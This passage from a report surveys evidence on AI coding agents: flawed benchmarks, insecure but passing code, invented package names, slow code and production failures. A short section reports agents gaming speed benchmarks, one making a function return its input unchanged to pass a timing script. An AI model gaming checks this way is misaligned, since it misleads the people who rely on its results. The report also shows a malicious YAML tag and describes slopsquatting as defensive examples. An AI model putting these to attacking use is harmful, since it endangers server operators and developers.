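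OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

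Overly strict tests and incomplete instructions in SWE-Bench Pro lower scores by making valid patches fail, while tests that cover too little of the requested feature raise scores by letting incomplete patches pass. Engineers picked low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents picked it for 4.1%. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either benchmark. Without those verdicts, outsiders cannot recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks.

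The errors an audit finds depend partly on how it selects its cases. OpenAI's February audit started from tasks that a model often failed, so it was bound to find tests that reject good code. Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed, and found tests that accept bad code. The two results are compatible. In a benchmark's average, the two kinds of error may partly cancel out. That does not help a team judging a single patch, which will be misled if the tests wrongly reject or accept it.

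### Evidence from late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of METR's blind review with models from late 2026. The nearest thing is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers write the criteria a patch must meet for them to merge it into their project, and programs and language models then apply those criteria. A patch that misses any criterion designated a blocker scores zero.

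*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task that asked for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The result on screen is identical, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. This was a blocker under the maintainer's criteria.

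Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, adds larger tasks and stricter criteria. Some criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a patch for a reported bug also fixes the same bug in neighbouring code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. These are weighted scores on deliberately hard tasks, so 45.5% is not the share of Opus 5.5's patches that maintainers would merge. Cognition sells a coding tool and, at the June launch, had no plans to release the tasks. Still, the results make it unlikely that better models have closed the gap METR measured.

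Maintainers report different experiences with AI-generated patches. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library, now involve AI. Over the past year, de Icaza writes, AI fixes have gone from wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the database engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that he still sees many patches that are "correct" but solve the wrong problem, or treat a symptom rather than the cause. Both could be right about their own projects, which attract different contributors.

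A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect standard. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that their odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 cases by hand and found that merge decisions also reflect a project's workflow and how much help people gave the agent.

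### Interpreting a pass rate

The share of an agent's patches that somebody could use is

*U* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*,

where *p* is the pass rate, *a* is the usable share of patches that pass, and *b* is the usable share of those that fail. A leaderboard reports only *p*. In METR's study, *p* was about 0.58 and *a*, after the adjustment, happened to be about 0.58 as well, which gives the 33% in the table. METR's small check of failing patches suggests that *b* was about 0.04, which would add only a point or two. On benchmarks with many overly strict tests, *b* could be a good deal higher.

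Pass rates remain useful for rough comparisons. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, the new ranking of the 30 agents correlated strongly with the old one, at 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. A large difference between two agents on the same tests therefore probably reflects a real difference in ability, at least for small, well-described repairs. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small, and Brand and Denain note that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them within an hour. A difference of a few points near the top is weak evidence of a difference in ability, since flawed tests or memorised fixes could easily account for it.

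A team cannot tell from a pass rate how many patches it could merge, because the share of passing patches that it could merge depends on the model, the project and the quality of the tests. That share is likely to be lower where the agent wrote all the tests. To estimate it for its own code, a team has to review a sample of patches that passed, roughly as METR's maintainers did.

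## Security of code that passes its tests

An ordinary test checks that a permitted use of a program succeeds, such as a customer logging in with the right password or an uploaded file appearing in the list. An attacker looks for a forbidden use that also succeeds. A program can do everything its users want and also do other things, which nobody will see until some input triggers them.

Tests cover only a few inputs, but a program is secure only if no input an attacker can send makes it do something forbidden. One bad input among billions is enough, because the attacker chooses which input to send.

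A program that gives the right answer to every input can still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 that wrote the password check for Django, the website framework. When an account has no usable password, a secure version still runs a dummy check so that the refusal takes about as long as any other. The agent's version refused at once. The refusal was correct, so the code would pass a test that checks only the answer, but an attacker who times the replies can work out which usernames exist and then target those accounts with phishing emails or stolen passwords.

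### From inspecting code to attacking it

Researchers first measured the security of generated code mostly by inspecting it. In *Asleep at the Keyboard* (2021), Pearce and colleagues found about 40% of GitHub Copilot's programs vulnerable, using manual reading and static analysis, in which a tool looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. The programs were short, averaging about 20 lines. The study did not test whether they worked, so it cannot show how many of the vulnerable ones would have passed a test suite.

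BaxBench (2025) came closer to that question. It has 392 tasks, according to Wu and colleagues, who compared it with their own Last Secure Code Benchmark. In each task, a model writes a whole backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Experts devised attacks to run against the finished service. The tests for a service that converts ZIP archives, for example, check whether an attacker can read a secret or overwrite files. But models start from an empty project, while coding agents often work in existing ones.

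SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues first released in December 2025, consists of 186 requests for features in existing Python projects. In every case, a human developer had built the feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and ran functional and security tests on the result.

They tested four models in three agent frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent framework had the highest share of working solutions, at 57%, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. About 79% of its working solutions were therefore vulnerable. Newer models were not necessarily safer. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the tasks that all four models solved, 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

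### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues published the Last Secure Code Benchmark in October 2026, with stronger models and more languages. It contains 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 come from public vulnerability records for known projects. Security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code.

The researchers turned each vulnerability into three tasks by removing different amounts of code:

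- the function or functions around the flaw, with a median of 94 lines;
- every file that the fix had touched, with a median of 480 lines;
- a larger part of the project's source code, with a median of 2,480 lines.

In all 450 tasks, the agent works from a specification that contains no security guidance. Reviewers checked that every clause was true of both the vulnerable code and the fixed code, so that the specification neither revealed the flaw nor required it. The agent can build the project, run it and write its own tests.

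Two hidden test suites grade the result, with an average of about 11 functional and 7 security tests. The security tests attack the running program and check what happens. Before accepting a task, the researchers confirmed that the functional tests passed on both the vulnerable and fixed versions of the original code, and that the security suite passed only on the fixed one. They also pasted the fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how a program runs, and rejected any security suite that then passed. This check catches tests that only search the source code for particular words, as many of the tests inherited from an earlier dataset did.

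A program that does nothing passes every security test, so the main score counts only solutions that pass both the functional and security tests. Each agent attempted each task once.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
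| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Every agent most often produced a program that worked but was vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 did so in 297 of 450 attempts. Agents that wrote more working programs did not reliably write more secure ones. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest security score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote far fewer working programs than GLM-5.3, but the same share of each agent's working programs was secure.

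All six models had lower functional pass rates on larger tasks, but their code was not always less secure. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that were both working and secure rose from 20.0% on the smallest tasks to 30.7% on the largest. This share also rose for Claude Fable 5 and Kimi-K3, and fell for the other three models. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure, which can lead it to reproduce the original flaw, while an agent writing a whole module can design its own checks. This explanation remains a conjecture because the results were mixed.

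Agents were also inconsistent. Claude Fable 5 secured all three task versions for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities, so success on one version is weak evidence that the model recognized the vulnerability. Of the 450 tasks, 198 were secured by at least one of the six agents and 252 by none.

### A YAML importer that passes every functional test

One of the Java tasks shows how a careful agent can produce a program like this. The project exports a set of configurations as a ZIP archive of files in YAML, a text format for settings with lines such as `timeout: 30`, and also imports such archives. The agent had to rewrite the file that does this from a 208-line specification, which required each entry to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping" but left the choice of parser settings to the agent.

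Kimi-K3 wrote a 207-line class that reads each entry with the default settings of SnakeYAML, a common Java library:

```java
new Yaml().load(text)
```

This handles `timeout: 30` correctly. But YAML also has tags, and with these settings a tag that begins with two exclamation marks can name any Java class, which the parser then creates. An uploaded file might contain a line such as this:

```yaml
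note: !!java.io.FileWriter ["marker.txt"]
```

Creating a `FileWriter` opens a file for writing, so when the parser creates one, whoever uploaded the archive can make the server create a file. Other classes allow worse attacks, including one in the benchmark that makes the server contact a machine the attacker controls.

All 14 functional tests passed and all four security tests failed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed both suites, because they gave the parser a safe constructor that rejects such tags. In essence, they wrote:

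```java
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)
```

The safe version takes two more words. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's file did not compile.

Kimi-K3 wrote its own test program, found and fixed a bug that reported success even though nothing had been imported from a corrupt archive, and submitted its work only after 33 checks had passed. None of those checks used an archive built to do harm. More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped. Across the benchmark, attempts that worked but were vulnerable generally took about as many steps as those that were also secure.

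### Local checks and unstated policies

The agents avoided some kinds of flaw far more often than others. Wu and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into eight families using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of security flaw types. The last column below pools all six models.

| Family | Vulnerabilities | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
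| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization (turning stored text back into objects, as in the YAML case) | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery (making a server fetch something it should not) | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

The bottom figure is starker as a count. Eight vulnerabilities, three tasks each and six models make 144 attempts, and one of them succeeded.

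Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the defence comes from. Memory safety mostly depends on local checks, and a programmer can see from the code itself that they are needed. In one task, the missing code was part of libheif, a library that reads images, and had to follow a chain of references from one image to another. A malformed file may contain an empty list of references. Five of the six models wrote a loop that handles an empty list, as good programmers do out of habit. GPT-5.6 Sol took the first item without checking that there was one, as the original vulnerable code did, and its version crashed on the malformed files.

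Information exposure depends on policies about which data the program may reveal and to whom, and often no line of code states them. In a task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, the missing code was a nine-line structure with a field for a key and a field for its password. The program prints its configuration in reports that users often publish. GLM-5.3 copied the way neighbouring structures labelled their fields, which caused the password to appear in the reports. All six models did the same. The correct version differs only in the labels that keep the two fields out of the output.

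The distinction fits the two ends of the table better than the middle. Access control is largely a matter of policy, yet the agents did about as well on it as on deserialization, where a single safe setting is enough. Results also differ widely within a family. Agents produced working and secure code in 34.7% of attempts when the risk was operating-system command injection, 19.4% for SQL injection (the flaw in the `find_user` function), and 4.9% for code injection.

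It is also debatable whether a missing policy is always the agent's mistake. In a task from LocalAI, an application that runs AI models, the specification described a function that fetches whatever an address points to, including files on the server's own disk. All six agents wrote a function that would read any file, including the system's list of user accounts. The fix restricts reading to one directory, which nothing in the specification suggested. A developer with security training might have asked about it, but another might reasonably have built what the specification described. The syft case is harder to excuse because the field was plainly a password.

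### What a reminder changes

These results apply to agents whose users never mention security. The researchers then added one sentence to every task to ask for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", and reran four of the models.

| Model | Secure and working, no reminder | With reminder | Change in functional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
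| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

Three of the four improved by 15 to 21 points, with little effect on whether their code worked. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the solutions to most tasks remained insecure, and infer that models still lack knowledge of secure coding. But the gains show that missing knowledge explains only part of the original result, because GPT-5.6 Sol could write secure solutions to many tasks that it had solved insecurely by default. This is roughly what one would expect from training that rewards secure and insecure working code equally, although the experiment does not test the cause.

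The reminder helped most where a standard defence exists. For the three models that improved, about half of the solutions to deserialization, path-handling and memory-safety tasks now worked and were secure. Information exposure and server-side request forgery tasks still had some of the lowest rates of working, secure solutions. A general request for security does not specify which data is confidential.

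Reminders helped less in SusVibes, where only 11.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions were both working and secure, even with a general instruction to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried more specific security guidance. When the agent first had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, its share of working and secure solutions rose to 14.5%, but its functional pass rate fell from 57% to 50%. When the prompt named the exact type of weakness to avoid, the figures were 15.1% and 55.4%. The researchers suspect that the extra attention to security led the agent to neglect some functional requirements. The later models in the Last Secure Code Benchmark may be better at meeting both demands, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, so comparing them cannot establish that.

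### Invented package names

An agent can also introduce a vulnerability by relying on a package that does not exist, even if it writes no faulty lines. Most programs use packages of other people's code, which developers download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes make up plausible package names. Normally this is harmless because the installation fails and somebody corrects the mistake. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and can run the attacker's code before the first test starts. If the package also provides the functions that the program calls, the tests may pass. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

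Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist at the time. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues had found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer group, was close to the commercial ones. The lowest rate has barely changed from 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo's was 3.59%.

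An earlier version of the study reported higher figures. It had counted some correct code as wrong because a Python package's name in the registry can differ from the name used in the program. For example, a developer installs `opencv-python` but writes `import cv2`. Checking every name against the live registries reduced each model's rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering just one of them. Few people seem to have tried. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) had been registered within roughly six months, and npm had removed one of those packages as malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, so more of them could be attacks, or their owners could be researchers reserving the names. A list of the 104 names was accidentally public for those six months. This had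 no detectable effect on registrations, but the sample was too small to reveal a modest one. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

The tests used models without tools, and an agent that can search a registry should invent fewer package names. Small models that people run on their own computers may invent more when a prompt is designed to elicit them. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found rates of 0% to 10% on routine requests and 40% to 73% on such prompts. Checking that a package exists does not protect users once an attacker has registered the invented name, so their detector also examines the package's history and description.

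### How far the benchmark rates apply

It would be a mistake to conclude from the Last Secure Code Benchmark that three quarters of all AI-generated programs are vulnerable. Every task comes from a place where earlier code had a vulnerability, and much ordinary code offers no comparable opening. Suppose that a share *t* of working programs involve such an opening, and that the agent leaves it open with probability *v*. The share of working programs with a flaw of this kind is then

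*t* × *v*.

On the benchmark, about 72% of Claude Fable 5's working programs are vulnerable when the task leaves an opening for a vulnerability. If one in twenty of its working programs had such an opening (a figure chosen only for illustration), about 3.6% of all its working programs would be vulnerable. If three in ten did, the share would be about 22%. The benchmark doesn't estimate how many programs have an opening, but the proportion must be much higher among payment systems than among scripts that rename photographs.

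The researchers also favoured hard cases. They ranked the public vulnerabilities by project size and by how many files and lines the fix changed, then drew mostly from the top of the ranking for each language. Agents may do better where the fix is small, so *v* itself could be lower in everyday work. It may also have fallen since the tests, which did not include the later Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

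The benchmark also makes agents look safer than they are because its security tests only try attacks related to one known vulnerability, and an agent may add a different one. *SecureVibeBench* (2025), a similar project, includes an example that compares an agent's patch with a human developer's for the same request. Only the agent's patch runs an operating-system command to create a folder, an extra step that nobody asked for and that gives an attacker a possible route to running other commands. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) found 53 vulnerabilities in patches that four agents wrote for SWE-bench. None matched both the type and the file of a vulnerability that the human developers had introduced when fixing the same issue.

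The benchmark also can't show that people would have done better. The original human code would score zero on the security tests, but its vulnerability is the reason the task exists, so that score doesn't indicate how another developer would do. A fair comparison would give developers time to build and test code from the same specifications, without mentioning security, and then run the same attacks. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report testing a human group this way.

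### Comparisons with human code

The largest direct comparison is by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. They took 787,562 functions from open-source projects and had three models write each one again from its name, inputs and descriptive comment. They then used Semgrep, a static analysis tool, to search the original and generated versions for signs of vulnerability. The table gives the share of functions with at least one finding. The OpenAI model is GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

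| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

All three models did worse than people in Java, and two of them clearly did worse in Python. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Python had about six times as many signs of command injection as the human code. About half of the findings in the human Python code were of one type that the tool rates as low severity. The results were closer in C, where human code had 13,565 high-severity findings, more than any model's code, mostly because people wrote more code that could overflow a block of memory.

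The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models left out error handling and unusual cases. Dividing the total findings in C by average function length gives roughly 8 findings per thousand lines for people and 12 for gpt-oss-20B. Whether the models' C code is safer therefore depends on whether one counts findings per function or per line, though gpt-oss-20B has fewer high-severity findings by either measure.

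The conditions also favoured the human code. The human programmers could see the whole project, and some of their code had probably been reviewed and repaired, whereas each model had one attempt and a short description. The models are also old, and the researchers did not check whether the generated functions worked. A suspicious pattern is not always exploitable.

A smaller test with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, suggests that a gap remains but has narrowed. On 600 functions, Semgrep flagged 30.2% of the model's versions and 22.7% of the human ones. The difference was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C and not statistically significant in Java. The researchers chose these functions because at least two of the older models had made similar mistakes on them, which biases the comparison against AI. Task selection also affects SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark,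 where it rules out a good score for the original human code.

By contrast, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found possible vulnerabilities less often in coding agents' real contributions than in people's. It searched pull requests to popular open-source projects for text patterns that often indicate a vulnerability. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of the pull requests by five coding agents and 4.6% of those by people. Hard-coded passwords and keys accounted for much of the difference, appearing in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. The share of pull requests with any of the patterns ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were several times larger than the other agents'.

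The differences between agents and people were negligible per line of code. Kraishan also warns that developers may give agents smaller and better-defined tasks, which would make the agents look safer. A simple text search cannot detect a missing permission check or most of the other policy failures that Wu and colleagues found. The data also end in July 2025. The study is a good reason to doubt that agents' contributions to well-run projects are full of obvious flaws, but it cannot rule out subtler ones.

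The result may also depend on who is supervising the agent. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) examined commits by developers who record their sessions with agents. Commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced 0.47 Semgrep findings per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written entirely by people. The researchers did not assign tasks at random either, so some of that gap may come from the kind of work that people hand over completely. Still, the result is consistent with the reminder experiment, in which agents wrote much safer code when asked to.

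## Slow code and failures in production

A test suite normally runs code on small inputs, one request at a time, on a machine where everything else is working. Code can pass these tests and still be too slow on production data, or fail when thousands of people use it at once.

### Checking a list for duplicates

Suppose a company wants to know whether any customer appears twice in a list. One approach is to compare every pair:

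```python
def has_duplicates(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

With *n* items, the function compares the first with the *n* − 1 items after it, the second with the *n* − 2 after that, and so on. If it finds no duplicate, the total number of comparisons is

(*n* − 1) + (*n* − 2) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

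Comparing every pair of items in a list takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 items and about 500 billion for a million. At ten million comparisons a second, the short list takes about half a millisecond and the long one about fourteen hours.

A faster version remembers the items it has already seen:

```python
def has_duplicates(items):
    seen = set()
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            return True
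        seen.add(item)
    return False
```

Python stores a set as a hash table. It calculates a number from each item and uses it to go almost directly to where the item would be. A lookup takes about as long in a large set as in a small one, so the total work grows roughly in proportion to *n*, and a million names should take about a second at most. But the function needs memory for the set.

Both versions give the same answer for any list of names, so a test that checks only the answer will accept either. The slow version takes only about a hundredth of a second even on 500 names, so a tester needs a very long list and a time limit to catch the problem. A time limit can also fail good code if the test machine is busy. On a short list, both versions would pass the three-second limit in the textbook reward function described earlier.

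### Speeding up real projects

GSO, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether agents can fix this kind of problem, using 102 tasks from ten popular Python projects, such as the numerical library NumPy. The agent gets the project as it stood before an expert programmer made it faster, plus a script that uses the slow function. It succeeds if its version passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the programmer's speed-up, according to Epoch AI's *GSO* page. At launch, the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks. By the end of April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41%.

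Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, built a larger benchmark of 498 tasks from nine Python projects. They score each task by the ratio

*R* = agent's speed-up / expert's speed-up.

In a task from the data library pandas, the expert made the code 20.5 times faster by avoiding a slow conversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut that worked only when no values were missing, which made the code 2.3 times faster. The ratio of its speedup to the expert's was about 0.11.

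Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score in the paper, 0.225, where matching the expert on every task would give 1. It looks like a dismal result, yet 43% of the same model's patches ran faster than the expert's. The explanation is that the benchmark uses a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/*R* and so gives very low ratios enormous weight. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the last would score

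498 / (497 + 1/0.001) ≈ 0.33.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined eight models that appeared on both leaderboards. They found that each model's ten worst SWE-fficiency tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. Five of the eight are shown here:

| Model | GSO: share of tasks at expert level | SWE-fficiency: official score | SWE-fficiency: median ratio |
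|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 |

On the median SWE-fficiency task, the best agents' code ran about as fast as the expert's. Their low official scores come mainly from a few tasks where the patch failed or was far slower than it should have been. The median is more relevant to a team that can measure its patches and discard the bad ones, but a team that ships patches without measuring them has reason to worry about the worst cases. The newest score on LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page is 0.348, for MiniMax M3.

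Chen and colleagues also reran the experts' patches on four types of cloud machine. In a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, the median expert patch reduced running time by only 0.03%, and just 11 of the 140 tasks met the benchmark's own standard on every run. A SWE-Perf score may therefore reflect timing noise as much as skill.

### Why agents settle for small gains

Ma and colleagues found that more than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. Agents tended to stop once they had any measurable improvement, well before they reached their step limit. They added caches and special cases more often than they restructured the slow code, and some of their shortcuts were wrong. One agent made a pandas function faster by having it return its input unchanged. The patch passed the timing script but would break other programs that used the function.

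Agents can game speed tests much as they game correctness tests, and other benchmarks have had the same problem. Cui and Ma (2026) found in *PERFOPT-Bench* that some of the largest speed-ups came from exploiting the benchmark. The GSO leaderboard now includes a second score that penalises such tricks.

Better measurements help agents write faster code. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a summary from a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. After each patch that passed its tests, the system measured the code's speed again and told the agent to continue, for up to five rounds. GPT-5.1 reached expert level on 39.2% of GSO tasks this way, compared with 19.6% in a standard agent framework. The system also beat the best of five separate attempts by a standard agent, at lower cost, so the gain did not come only from making more attempts. Many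 of the weaker results probably reflect inadequate measurement as well as limited ability to write fast code.

The code that newer models write still differs much more in speed than in correctness. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well 16 agents could speed up 32 scientific programs, such as a simulation of air flowing around a wing. Each agent had up to eight hours per program, and its version was compared with the original program, not an expert's version. Of the 512 results, 472 were correct, but 126 of the correct ones were less than 1.25 times as fast as the original. GPT-6.1 Terra got all 32 programs right but made only eight of them at least twice as fast. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cut running time the most, by 67.4% on average, compared with 59.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 47.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

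*Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which agents keep building on their own earlier code, shows a similar pattern. About 94% of the optimisation steps produced correct code, and 88% of the steps that missed full credit were correct but too slow.

In all these benchmarks, the agent's task is to make code faster, and in most it can also time the result. People rarely mention speed when they request a feature, so the scores don't measure how often agents write something like the slow duplicate check by default. The earlier finding that more capable models write more secure and maintainable code, but not more efficient code, suggests that better models will not automatically solve the problem. Efficiency also includes memory use, and *SWE-Opt* (2026) points out that current benchmarks mostly ignore it.

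### A compiler written by Claude

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 that tested agents on a task much larger than a patch. Over two weeks, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language, without internet access and with little human involvement, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines of Rust and could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including a deliberately difficult one from GCC, a widely used free compiler.

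The Claude compiler produced slow programs. Even with every optimisation switched on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation switched off, although Carlini had assigned one agent to make the output efficient. GCC is a hard comparison because people have been improving it for decades. But GCC without optimisations is a low standard, and the test results gave almost no indication that the new compiler would fall short of it.

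In one case, inefficiency stopped the compiler from working. An early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors needs code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The Claude compiler's code for this stage was correct but took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the agents used GCC for that stage instead.

The compiler also became harder to extend, and near the end of the project the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop new changes from breaking old code. These helped, but Carlini still lists frequent breakage among the compiler's limitations, and calls the quality of the code "reasonable" but nowhere near an expert's. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, was more generous. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes Lattner's view that Carlini's compiler resembles "a competent textbook implementation".

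Carlini judged that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so the specific defects may be out of date. But the compiler passed 99% of its tests without being one that somebody would want to use, and that problem is harder to dismiss as outdated because fixing it would not have improved the test results.

### Faults that appear only under real conditions

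Many problems in production occur because a program shares its data with other programs, depends on services that may be slow or unavailable, and receives user input that no tester thought of.

**Concurrency.** Suppose two people try to buy a theatre's last seat at the same moment. The program checks availability for both requests before it records either sale, so it sells the seat twice. A test that buys one seat at a time cannot expose this fault, called a race condition, because it depends on the order in which overlapping operations happen.

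Even a test with overlapping requests may miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a share *p* of requests, the chance that *N* independent test requests reveal it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

A thousand requests have about a 0.1% chance of triggering a one-in-a-million fault. In a service that handles ten million requests a day, the same fault will occur about ten times daily.

In July 2026, Microsoft installed a fix on the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 products. The fix had a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The bug was in production for more than three months before the outage of 13 November, according to Microsoft's initial report, as recounted in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026). Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

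**Partial outages.** Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, gives the example of an agent that makes a program retry a failed payment. If the payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, the program tries again and charges the customer twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. A test that uses a stand-in for the payment service will pass without the key unless the stand-in simulates a lost confirmation.

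Hall also describes an agent replacing an explicit validation rule with a general-purpose function that accepts an empty value. This causes a failure only when somebody leaves a field blank, and even then, code that catches every error and carries on can hide it.

These faults also occur without AI. In October 2025, a race condition at Amazon's cloud business deleted the network address of an important database service and disrupted many other services. Hall notes that the published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code. Agents could still make such faults more common by writing riskier code or by producing more changes than people can review.

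### AI adoption and delivery stability

DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who work in software, has the longest-running evidence on whether AI use and production failures go together. It measures delivery instability, which is roughly how often changes to live software go wrong and need repair. In its 2024 survey, greater AI use was associated with more instability and lower throughput, meaning that teams delivered fewer changes. In 2025, greater AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025).

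DORA's 2025 survey drew on nearly 5,000 people, according to Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. DORA estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report higher instability, but also greater personal effectiveness and better organisational performance. A summary by the software company cusy suggests that teams have adapted to AI's speed before their underlying systems could handle it safely.

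This is a statistical association in self-reported data. DORA adjusts for differences between respondents, but teams that use AI heavily may also choose riskier projects or release software more often for other reasons. The same result in two years is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that generated code is the cause.

DORA does not seem to have published a 2026 edition of its annual survey by early December, but it did release a report on the return on investment in AI. In the report's model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, according to a personal blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). If the company also ships twice as many changes, it would have 12 failures for every 5 it had before. Most of the increase would come from the extra volume, since the old failure rate would already produce 10. The post also cites a 242%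 rise in incidents per pull request. This is so much larger than the model's increase that the two figures probably come from different data.

### The "four in five" survey

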